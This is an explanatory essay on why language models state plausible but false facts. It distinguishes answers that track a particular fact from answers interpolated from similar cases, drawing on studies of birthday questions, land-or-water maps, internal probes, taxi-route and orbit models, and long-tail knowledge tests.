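# Plausible interpolation in language models: why some answers look accurate but mislead, and how users can detect them

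## How a language model comes to state a fact

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek write their replies by repeating that calculation. Developers fit the program to an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, and in the process it learns enough about the world to answer questions about chemistry, rivers or composers without looking anything up. It also gets things wrong, often in sentences that read just like its correct ones. A plausible false statement presented as fact is commonly called a *hallucination*.

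In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, is the paper's first author. On three separate attempts, the model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A reader who knew nothing about Kalai could tell from the three different dates that at least two were wrong, but couldn't have detected the error from a single reply.

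### One token at a time

Before the model does anything with a question, a small program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai and colleagues show the word DEEPSEEK split into D, EEP, SEE and K. A model's vocabulary typically runs to a hundred thousand tokens or more, digits and punctuation included. From there the work goes in rounds:

1. The model converts the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic.
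2. Out of the last layer comes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.
3. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is *sampling*.
4. It adds that token to the end of the text and goes back to step 1, until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

The formula in step 2 gives a token with score zᵢ the probability

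pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1 the scores go into the formula unchanged; a lower temperature favours the front-runners. The model card for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3-0324*, gives 0.3 as the setting in DeepSeek's own app. At 0.3, a token that started out twice as likely as its rival becomes about ten times as likely, because 2 raised to the power 1/0.3 is roughly 10.

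A date takes several rounds. Suppose the tokens of "03-07" are "03", a hyphen and "07". The probability of the whole answer is then a product: the probability of "03" given the question, times that of the hyphen given the question and "03", times that of "07" given everything before it. Once "15" is in place, the remaining rounds only have to complete a date that begins with 15, and they do it competently, with a hyphen and then a number from 01 to 12. All three of the wrong answers are real calendar dates in the format that the question asked for. None of the rounds compares the date with a record of Kalai's birthday. (Models that write out their reasoning before they answer run the same loop for longer.)

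The three replies also suggest something about the probabilities behind them. Kalai and colleagues used the DeepSeek app, where the low temperature makes the most likely answers even more likely to be chosen. If one date had held 90% of the probability at that setting, three attempts would have given three different dates less than 3% of the time. The probability was more likely spread over many dates, with none far ahead. Three replies are not much evidence, but they are consistent with guessing.

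Unlike a database, which returns an empty result when someone asks for a record it doesn't have, a language model has to produce a token in every round, because the probabilities of the possible tokens add up to one. *Abstention*, or declining to answer, is itself a piece of text such as "I don't know", and it appears only if its tokens are drawn instead of those of an answer. The birthday question invited the model to abstain by asking for a date only "if you know", but the model gave a date all three times.

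### Two stages of training

The scores depend on the model's *parameters*, the numbers that the layers use in their arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them and uses 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training sets these numbers automatically. In the first stage, called *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in passages of real text, and a program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is trained only to predict text.

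*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on plain web pages and e-books. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to Kalai's paper, points out that statements in the training text have no true or false labels, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. It is trained to predict the text of a page whether the birthday on it is right or wrong.

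A base model asked for a birthday may supply a date or continue with four more quiz questions, since web pages contain both patterns. *Post-training* is the later stage that turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. DeepSeek first trained its V3 model further on examples of good replies, then used reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies and adjusts its parameters towards those that score well. The company reports about 2.66 million hours of processor time for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, which is less than 0.2% of the total. Nearly everything DeepSeek-V3 absorbed about particular people therefore probably came from pretraining. Post-training can change how the model uses that material, including how readily it declines to answer, and Kalai and colleagues note that reducing hallucination is often one of its aims.

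### What the parameters hold

Researchers think a language model recalls facts through links between internal patterns of activity. Its 671 billion parameters don't include a list of people and their birthdays. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised account of the process, using Michael Jordan as the example. Early on, the model combines the tokens of the name into one pattern that represents the basketball player. In layers known as MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parameters link that pattern to others, such as *plays basketball* or *Chicago Bulls player*. When the first pattern becomes active, these links add the others to the calculation, which raises the scores of tokens that fit them. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same layer can supply several facts in one pass. The paper also cites experiments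 in which researchers interfered with parts of a model and found that the MLP layers add most of this information.

A language model stores a fact as a set of connections. The connection from Einstein to 14 March was presumably reinforced many times in training. The one from Kalai to a day in autumn was reinforced little or not at all, but the more general connection between questions about birthdays and date-like answers is still strong. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the specific connection is missing, however. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that leading models such as GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in its tests but failed to recall 26–34% directly.

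Could a model simply keep its training text and look things up there? It hasn't the room. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured the capacity of small models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate carried over to DeepSeek-V3, which is a long extrapolation, the model could memorise some 300 gigabytes. Its training text would come to something like 58 terabytes, nearly two hundred times as much. (The second figure borrows a rate of about four bytes per token from Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*.)

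Noever and McKee's own experiment shows how much factual knowledge survives compression. They gave all 529,939 clues in an archive of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* to Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model that fits in a 9-gigabyte file. It got 67% of them right. It also got 65% right among clues broadcast after its training had ended, so it can't have been reciting old clues and their answers. IBM's Watson, which beat the show's champions in 2011, used a curated collection of roughly a billion documents. Qwen2.5-14B answered without any documents, using only a file about one eight-thousandth the size of the text it learned from. Noever and McKee describe the file's contents as a compressed, lossy representation that cannot reproduce the original text.

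Because a language model has no list of facts to edit, an error that would take a minute to fix in a table can be hard to correct. In 2024 the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who kept getting a wrong date of birth from ChatGPT, asked OpenAI to stop this. OpenAI replied that it could not, and did not disclose what data had led to the false date, according to a complaint that his organisation, Noyb, then filed with a European regulator (Fortune, 2024).

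Some of the newest models do contain lookup tables. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, observe that the standard design has no built-in way to look up knowledge and has to "simulate retrieval through computation". They add a component called Engram, which runs the last few tokens of the text through a hash function (a fixed recipe that turns any sequence into a row number) and fetches the matching rows from a very large table. A *gate* then scales the result according to how well it fits the context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next both have layers of this kind.

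But the rows hold learned numbers, like the rest of the model, so nobody could read a birthday from one. Unrelated phrases can also share a row. The hash function returns a row for every phrase, including phrases that never occurred in training, so even this lookup has no "record not found" result. The gate can suppress a poor match, but the rest of the network still supplies an answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every entry in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's tables to zero and tested the model on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people, books and places. Accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points, more than two thirds of its original level, but the answers stayed well formed. In a milder version of the experiment, they heavily compressed the tables instead of erasing them and asked who wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers*. The model had correctly answered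 Anthony Burgess when its tables were intact. After the compression it answered Ellen Gilchrist, another fiction writer, which shows that it had lost the fact but could still produce the right sort of name.

The *latent model* is the picture of the world implicit in a language model's parameters. People can study it only indirectly, through the model's answers or through measurements of the activity inside the network. Its picture of Einstein is detailed, but its picture of Kalai seems to contain only a person, a profession and some idea of what birthdays look like.

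### Two birthdays, one form

A model asked for Albert Einstein's birthday gives the correct answer, "14-03". Kalai and colleagues use this date as an example of a fact that appears often in the training text, and they say that large models rarely get such facts wrong. The wrong answer "15-06" has the same format and also expresses no doubt.

Errors in longer answers aren't much easier to spot. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001. GPT-4o named the right university and gave a plausible title for a thesis in the field. The extra detail makes the answer look more like knowledge, but it came from the same loop that produced the dates.

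The two cases probably differed before sampling. For Einstein, nearly all of the probability should be on one date, and for Kalai it seems to have been scattered across many. These probabilities are one source of *confidence*, a number for how likely an answer is to be right. Confidence can also come from the model's own statement of how sure it is or from the agreement between repeated answers. But sampling produces a single date in both cases, and that date is all the user of an ordinary chat window sees. Kalai and colleagues concede that reporting the number in words can sound absurd, and give the example of a chatbot that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

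Web search helps, but the answer still depends partly on the latent model. In DeepSeek's app, the software pastes the search results into the prompt ahead of the user's question, and the model then predicts the answer as before. The accompanying instructions tell the model to "evaluate and filter" the results, since some will have little to do with the question. They also allow it to add a sentence or two of related information when a factual answer is very short. The model uses what is already in its parameters to decide whether a page is about the right Adam Kalai, and the added information may come from there too. If the search finds nothing useful, the model has to rely on its parameters again, as it did when it gave the three dates. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but deny that it eliminates the problem.

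The answers "14-03" and "15-06" raise three questions. The first is how an answer that depends on the particular fact (*tracking*) differs from one that only follows the pattern of similar cases (*interpolation*). The second is whether any measurement can show which of the two a given answer is. The third is what a reader can do with only the five characters on the screen.

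## Tracking a fact and interpolating one

If Albert Einstein had been born on 2 June and every biography said so, a language model trained on those biographies would presumably answer "02-06". If Adam Kalai had been born in February rather than in autumn, and any page mentioning his birthday said so, DeepSeek-V3 would probably still have produced dates like "03-07" and "15-06", because those answers don't seem to have come from his real birthday.

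An answer *tracks* a fact if it would have been different had the fact and the texts reporting it been different. A model *interpolates* when it answers from the pattern of similar cases, so that the probabilities of its possible answers would be about the same whatever the particular fact was. The answers themselves can vary because the model draws tokens at random according to those probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, but the probability of each date would have been about the same if the birthday had been in February.

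### Nozick's condition and four kinds of answer

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar test for human knowledge in 1981, to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of a soldier in a tank who correctly believes that a person is a civilian. The soldier would have believed the same of a combatant, so he or she doesn't know that the person is a civilian.

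Nozick's condition, *sensitivity*, requires that if the belief were false, the person would not hold it. Philosophers often state this in terms of possible worlds, as *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) does: in the closest worlds where the statement is false, the person does not believe it. These worlds otherwise differ from ours as little as possible. For example, Einstein's birthday might be in June, but physics and the calendar would be the same. Nozick paired sensitivity with *adherence*, which requires that the person would still hold the belief in nearby situations where it is true. A model that gives the right birthday when a question is worded one way and a wrong birthday when it is worded another way has trouble meeting the adherence condition.

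Tracking differs from sensitivity in two ways. A language model meets Einstein only in text, so the imagined change has to include the texts. And Nozick was defining knowledge, which has to be true, whereas an answer can follow its sources into an error. That leaves four possibilities:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked | Einstein's birthday: 14 March | Louis Armstrong's birthday, learned from older books: 4 July 1900 |
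| Interpolated | The native language of a little-known notary from Lyon: French | Kalai's birthday: 15 June |

For most of the twentieth century, reference books gave the birthday that Armstrong used. In the 1980s a researcher found a baptismal record that gave his date of birth as 4 August 1901. A model trained only on the older books would repeat their mistake. Training it on more accurate books would correct this.

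The notary is invented, but "French" would very likely be right for a real one. The model would give the same answer about a Lyon notary who had grown up speaking Portuguese. A reader who checks "French" for a real notary and finds it correct may then trust the model on that notary's date of birth, where answering from similar cases amounts to picking a day out of 365.

### Land or water

Retraining a large model on altered biographies of Einstein to see whether its answers change would be very expensive. It is cheaper to look for interpolation by asking a model about thousands of neighbouring facts and examining the pattern of its errors. In August 2025 a blogger did this with facts about the Earth's surface.

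The blogger took points at regular steps of latitude and longitude, mostly two degrees apart, which makes about 16,000 points for the globe. For each point the model received a separate prompt with the coordinates and an instruction to reply "Land" or "Water" and nothing else. The blogger then read off the probabilities that the model gave to the two words and rescaled them to add up to one:

p(land) = P("Land") / (P("Land") + P("Water")).

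That number set the shade of one pixel. When a company did not disclose probabilities, the blogger usually asked about each point four times and counted the replies. The blogger asked each question separately, so the model could not use its earlier answers to make the map consistent. The project cost about $100.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series shows the effect of size most clearly, because its models share one design but vary in size. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, produced a map that was all land. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's map had more land in the north-east than in the south-west, which is broadly true of the Earth. At 7 billion, the map had separate smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be. Africa and South America became recognisable at the next size, and the larger Qwen models produced sharper edges. The best maps at the time, from Meta's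 Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had crisp coastlines.

The smooth, elliptical blobs suggest that the 7-billion model answered according to how far a point lay from the middle of a continent. A model that had memorised only the coordinates of cities would have produced specks of land around them, with water in between. Many of the maps also joined Madagascar to Africa, although the channel between them is some 400 kilometres wide. "Land" is the natural guess for a point in that channel because there is land on both sides, and a model that guesses this way would answer "Land" whether Madagascar was an island or a peninsula.

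Such a guess still depends on geography. If Africa were open ocean and every atlas showed that, the blob would be missing. An interpolated answer depends on neighbouring facts but not on the fact in question. A model that draws the coast of Mozambique correctly, by contrast, has presumably learned something about that coast in particular.

Several readers of the experiment raised doubts about what the maps measure. One pointed out that the training text must contain long tables of coordinates, so a good map need not show any grasp of space. That may be right, but an answer that comes from a table of coordinates tracks the fact about as directly as an answer can. A more serious doubt is that coordinate questions may understate what a model knows, since a person who can sketch the continents from memory might do badly if asked about 34° S, 18° E. One reader had earlier got GPT-4 to draw outlines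 of countries that showed more geographical knowledge than the coordinate questions did. Post-training also affects the results. A version of Qwen2.5 adapted for programming drew a much worse map than the general version built on the same base model. The maps therefore show the latent model only through one kind of question.

### Addresses without neighbours

Even the 7-billion-parameter model did far better than chance, which was possible because land comes in large pieces. If 15° N, 12° E and 15° N, 14° E are both land, the point halfway between them very probably is too.

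One reader asked what would happen with what3words instead. This service divides the Earth's surface into three-metre squares and gives each one a three-word address. Neighbouring squares have unrelated addresses, so knowing that two addresses are on land tells you nothing about a third. Another reader tested GPT-5, with web search switched on, using an address in Westminster, in central London. The model found nothing under that address and concluded that it was probably in the sea. When other addresses are no help, the best available guess is whatever is most common, and sea covers about 71% of the planet.

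Westminster is the same place under either system, but interpolation depends on a pattern that connects the way a question names its subject with the answer. FixPhrase, a less well-known scheme, gives neighbouring squares four-word addresses that usually share their first three words, so a model that had seen enough of them could interpolate again. People's names are an intermediate case. You can infer a good deal about someone's likely language and country from their name, but next to nothing about the day they were born, so a model can interpolate an obscure person's nationality well but their birthday badly.

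Interpolation works when similar cases have similar answers, as with climates, coastlines and native languages. Birthdays, dissertation titles and telephone numbers are arbitrary, so a model can learn what an answer should look like but has no pattern for working out the correct one.

### Reading a map from the inside

The land-or-water maps are based on models' answers, but Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked at the activity inside the network. They ran 39,585 place names, including Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through Meta's open Llama-2 models and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They used part of the list to fit a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each number in the recorded activity by a weight and adds up the results to estimate latitude and longitude. They then tested the formula on places they had held back.

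For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an R² of 0.911 on places around the world. R² is the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average location scores 0. The score was 0.864 on places in the United States but only 0.359 on schools, churches, bridges and housing projects in New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected the low New York score because most of these places are obscure. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe scored nearly as well on the world list (0.881) but only 0.219 on the New York list.

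A high R² doesn't prove that the network contains a map. The network might hold only a marker for each country, and the probe could then learn to put everything French in the centre of France. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one whole country left out, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, still much better than chance. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Leaving out a New York borough gave an error of 0.433.

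A probe that placed every French landmark near the centre of France would track the country but interpolate the position within it. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated the experiment on a globe with the small open model Llama-3-8B. After excluding some 7,000 landmarks for which the model had named the wrong country, he found an average error of 535 miles, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. An estimate with an error that large can usually identify the right continent but not the right street.

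Commenters on that post objected that simple counts of which place names occur near each other in text also yield rough maps. They are right, and this is a reason not to read too much understanding into the result. But the map still tracks where places are, because if Lyon were in Poland, the names around it in the text would be Polish and the map would change.

A probe may still extract information that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that respond to dates, and when they fixed one of these neurons at different values in the 7-billion-parameter model, the model's predicted decade for a song, a film and a book changed. So the model uses at least some of this information in its answers. How much of it a probe finds can depend on the prompt. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues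 (2026) fitted similar probes to models that accept photographs as input, and in a Qwen model the R² for landmarks rose to 0.88 when the prompt asked for coordinates.

### Good directions and a tangled map

A model can also give correct answers while tracking very little. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) only on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route was a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as N, NE or E. The models learned to predict the next turn and never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

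Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence of tracking, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds a thousand disks, columns are so rarely full that a program can name one at random, without tracking the board, and still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

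Their stricter test uses pairs of different routes that lead to the same corner with the same destination ahead. On a real map, both routes can continue in the same ways. A model with a perfect map would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random wanderings scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the second model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors could not explain the first map's flaws.

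The weakness showed when the models had to take detours. When the shortest-route model had a 1% chance at each turn of being forced onto a random legal street, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The model trained on random wanderings was affected far less, and 74% of its routes were still valid when the chance was 75%.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the models were far from having recovered the street map turned out to be wrong for the random-wandering model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. They could tell from the activity when the taxi was at a given intersection, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. When they edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection, the model chose the turn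 that was right for the new intersection in 93% of 200 test scenes.

The model made errors because it lost track of its position on the map. The errors clustered late in long trips when the destination was still far away, a situation that almost never occurred in training. The signal for the current position weakened, and the signal for another intersection could override it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test to avoid trips that demand longer planning than those in training, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for a bad map. But Beckmann and colleagues also examined models trained on shortest routes, and only 13–17% of intersections met the 90% standard in those models, so they seem to have given excellent directions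 without a good map.

Neither kind of failure is visible in a single answer. A model may give an illegal turn even though it has stored the street in its parameters, much as large language models fail to recall some facts they have stored. It may also give a legal turn that it would have given even if the street plan were different.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a sequel to the street study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer of 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers had calculated the orbits from Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then trained the model further to predict this force and searched for the formula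 that best described its output. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance, so the predicted force would be the same wherever the planet was.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were fed into the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own token. At the start of training, nothing in the tokens indicated which strips were adjacent, and after 20 billion tokens the model had only partly learned this. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training, and their transformer learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations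 of Newtonian forces.

These taxi and orbit models are small and do one thing each, so the percentages don't measure how a chatbot behaves. But the orbit model shows that the same model can track the facts in one answer and not in another. The positions it gave depended on the planet in question, but the forces it gave for the same planet did not depend on the real force.

### Is everything interpolation, or nothing?

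Some critics hold that a neural network can only interpolate, which would make the distinction between tracking and interpolation empty. They have a sound mathematical point. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) explains that a common type of network computes a surface made of many flat pieces joined at their edges, and training adjusts the pieces until the surface fits the data. Freeborn writes that, taken literally, "neural networks really are sophisticated curve fitters".

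But fitted curves differ in how much they depend on any one data point. Take a chart with a hundred people along the bottom and a dot above each for their birthday, as a day of the year. One possible fit is a flat line at the average height. If Einstein's dot moves up by 100 days, the line rises by one day. Another fit is a jagged curve through every dot, and at Einstein's position it rises by the full 100 days. Statisticians call this ratio *leverage*:

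leverage = change in the fitted value at a point / change in the data at that point.

It is 1/100 for the flat line and 1 for the jagged curve. Both are curve fitting, but only the jagged curve tracks Einstein's birthday. (The vocabulary is unhelpful here. Machine-learning researchers say that a network is in the "interpolation regime" when it reproduces all of its training data without error, which describes the jagged curve.)

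Freeborn treats memorisation as the limiting case in which a system understands nothing, because it has stored the data without finding any pattern in them. Ranking memorisation below generalisation makes sense for planetary orbits, because Kepler's ellipses are more useful than a list of past positions. But birthdays have no pattern worth finding, so there is nothing to learn beyond the dates themselves. Whether a model should memorise or generalise therefore depends on the question, and problems arise when it generalises about a fact it could only have memorised.

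The opposite objection is that models hardly ever interpolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation geometrically. If the training examples were pins in a board, their *convex hull* would be the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a new example falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

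On a flat board most new pins soon land inside the band, but with more dimensions this becomes rare. For points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of earlier points exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d.

The formula gives about 50 points in 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 100. The lists of numbers inside the Llama-2 models have at least 4,096 entries, and for 4,096 dimensions the formula gives a number more than 600 digits long. Real data are not scattered evenly, but Balestriero and colleagues found the same trend in three standard collections of images. They conclude that current models are extrapolating, and that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do on new cases.

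Others would choose a different space. According to Freeborn, François Chollet had already argued in 2019 that the relevant interpolation is often along a curved surface that has far fewer dimensions and that natural data are thought to lie close to. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most new examples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. Closeness to the training examples predicted accuracy better than whether an example was inside the hull. Freeborn thinks that both sides are probably right, each about its own space. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) further divides the cases outside the hull, using "hyperpolation" for those that need a direction in which the data do not vary at all.

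The geometrical definitions describe where a question lies relative to the training data, so they don't determine whether the answer tracks a fact. The counterfactual test addresses that by examining what the answer depends on. A question about Einstein's birthday worded in a new way may well lie outside the hull, but the answer will still track the fact. The question about Kalai's birthday could lie well inside the hull, surrounded by thousands of questions about other people's birthdays, which give the model a pattern to fall back on.

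### Mixed answers and matters of degree

One weakness of the counterfactual definition is the phrase "the fact and the texts reporting it". Had Armstrong been born on some other day in 1901, he would probably still have claimed 4 July 1900, and the old books would have printed it. A model that repeats this date fails Nozick's standard, because it relies on books whose date did not depend on when Armstrong was born. The answer counts as tracking here because the imagined change includes the texts. This is deliberate, since the model has correctly reported sources that are wrong, but it is little help to a reader who cares only about the truth.

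The test also makes little sense for mathematics, because 17 × 23 could not be anything other than 391. For such questions, one can change the numbers and see whether the answer changes correctly. Answers that a model derives from other facts are easier to classify. If a model works out the distance between two towns from their coordinates, without any text that states the distance, it tracks the distance through the coordinates.

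The line between tracking a fact and interpolating one is vague mostly because an answer can depend on the fact to different degrees. Leverage can take any value between 1/100 and 1, with no obvious point at which interpolation ends. The probe that misses by 535 miles does depend on where a landmark is, but only coarsely. Similarly, a single web page with Kalai's birthday on it might raise the probability of the right date from 1 in 365 to 1 in 20. The answer would then depend on the fact but still be wrong most of the time. In principle, researchers could measure this dependence by training the same model with and without the page. Outsiders cannot do that for a commercial model, so they have to rely on indirect signs such as the spread of repeated answers.

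Longer answers usually mix tracked and interpolated claims, as GPT-4o's description of Kalai's dissertation did. GPT-4o got the university right, possibly drawing on text about Kalai, but invented a title typical of theses in the field. Because one sentence can contain both kinds, each claim has to be tested separately. A reader who confirmed the university would still not know whether the title was correct.

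## Where the gaps in a model's knowledge lie

Anyone who knew how little information about Adam Kalai's birthday is on the web could have predicted that DeepSeek-V3 would have trouble with the question before it gave its three dates. A *region* is a set of questions alike in subject, rarity or form, such as questions about the birthdays of living computer scientists. In a *sparse region*, the training text contained little or no information about the answers. Most sparse regions lie in the *long tail*, the very large number of people, places and things that rarely appear in texts. Companies seldom publish their training text, so researchers usually have to find these regions indirectly.

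### Counting documents, then page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested open models on quiz questions and counted the documents in their public training text that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet was born. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand. The count is crude, because in a hand check of 300 of these documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

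Rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents. In an experiment close to the counterfactual test for tracking, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a long way on questions that had had many relevant documents, which suggests that those answers depended on the documents. It hardly fell on questions that had had few, which the model answered about equally badly both times.

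The document counts agreed closely across five text collections that different groups had built in different ways, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Models from different companies therefore probably share many gaps.

Counting documents took weeks of computing and needs training text that most companies keep private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject is, and introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and OpenAI's far larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. Both groups suggested that increasing model size alone would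 not solve this problem any time soon.

Some types of question did not follow the pattern. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something was in, and it did not fall for less popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues think the models used clues in the names, and for questions about colour they often gave a common answer such as red. Accuracy that stays level as popularity falls is a sign of interpolation, because the model is answering without relying on text about the particular subject. Low popularity is therefore a better guide to what a model hasn't learned than to what it will get wrong.

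### How long the tail is

Newer models still do worse on obscure subjects. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. A program split each description into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. It found support for 74% of the claims about the most-viewed rivers and 50% of those about the least-viewed. For disasters, the share fell from 88% to 63%. Yet GPT-5 made almost as many claims about an obscure river (27 on average) as about a famous one (30).

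An unsupported claim may still be true, since a short article leaves a lot out. But adding search results and linked pages to the evidence raised the figure for obscure rivers only to 52–53%.

Even these obscure rivers are well documented compared with most. Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, lists 426,449 rivers, and fewer than 10% have an English Wikipedia article. Braslavski and colleagues also left out articles that editors had marked as too short, which removed more than half of the remaining articles. The 81 most popular rivers account for a third of all the views.

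A subject's fame also depends on the language. English and Chinese page views had a correlation of 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for disasters. The checking program found support for 38% of GPT-5's claims about rivers in Chinese, compared with 55% in English. Some of that difference comes from the program itself, which scored Chinese text too harshly in a separate trial.

### Stored but out of reach

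Some wrong answers about obscure rivers may be failures of recall rather than missing knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes the two with WikiProfile, a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. The researchers asked 13 models every question eight times, with and without *thinking* (letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers), and graded more than four million answers.

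One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group, Friends Again. To find out whether a model has stored this, the researchers show it the article up to the point where Paterson's name comes next. The model either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name. They then take the article away and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist in different wordings, which is the *direct* order because the article mentions the band first. The other two give Paterson's name and ask for the band, which is the *reverse* order. The grade for a question *q* is

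g(q) = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers).

A model has *encoded* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the article text. It *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four questions without the article text.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
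| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B (small, open) | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B (very small, open) | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not otherwise recall. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so thinking seems mainly to help a model recall what it has stored.

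This changes the 2022 papers' account of the long tail. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. For obscure subjects that have a Wikipedia article, most failures are now failures to recall facts the model has encoded.

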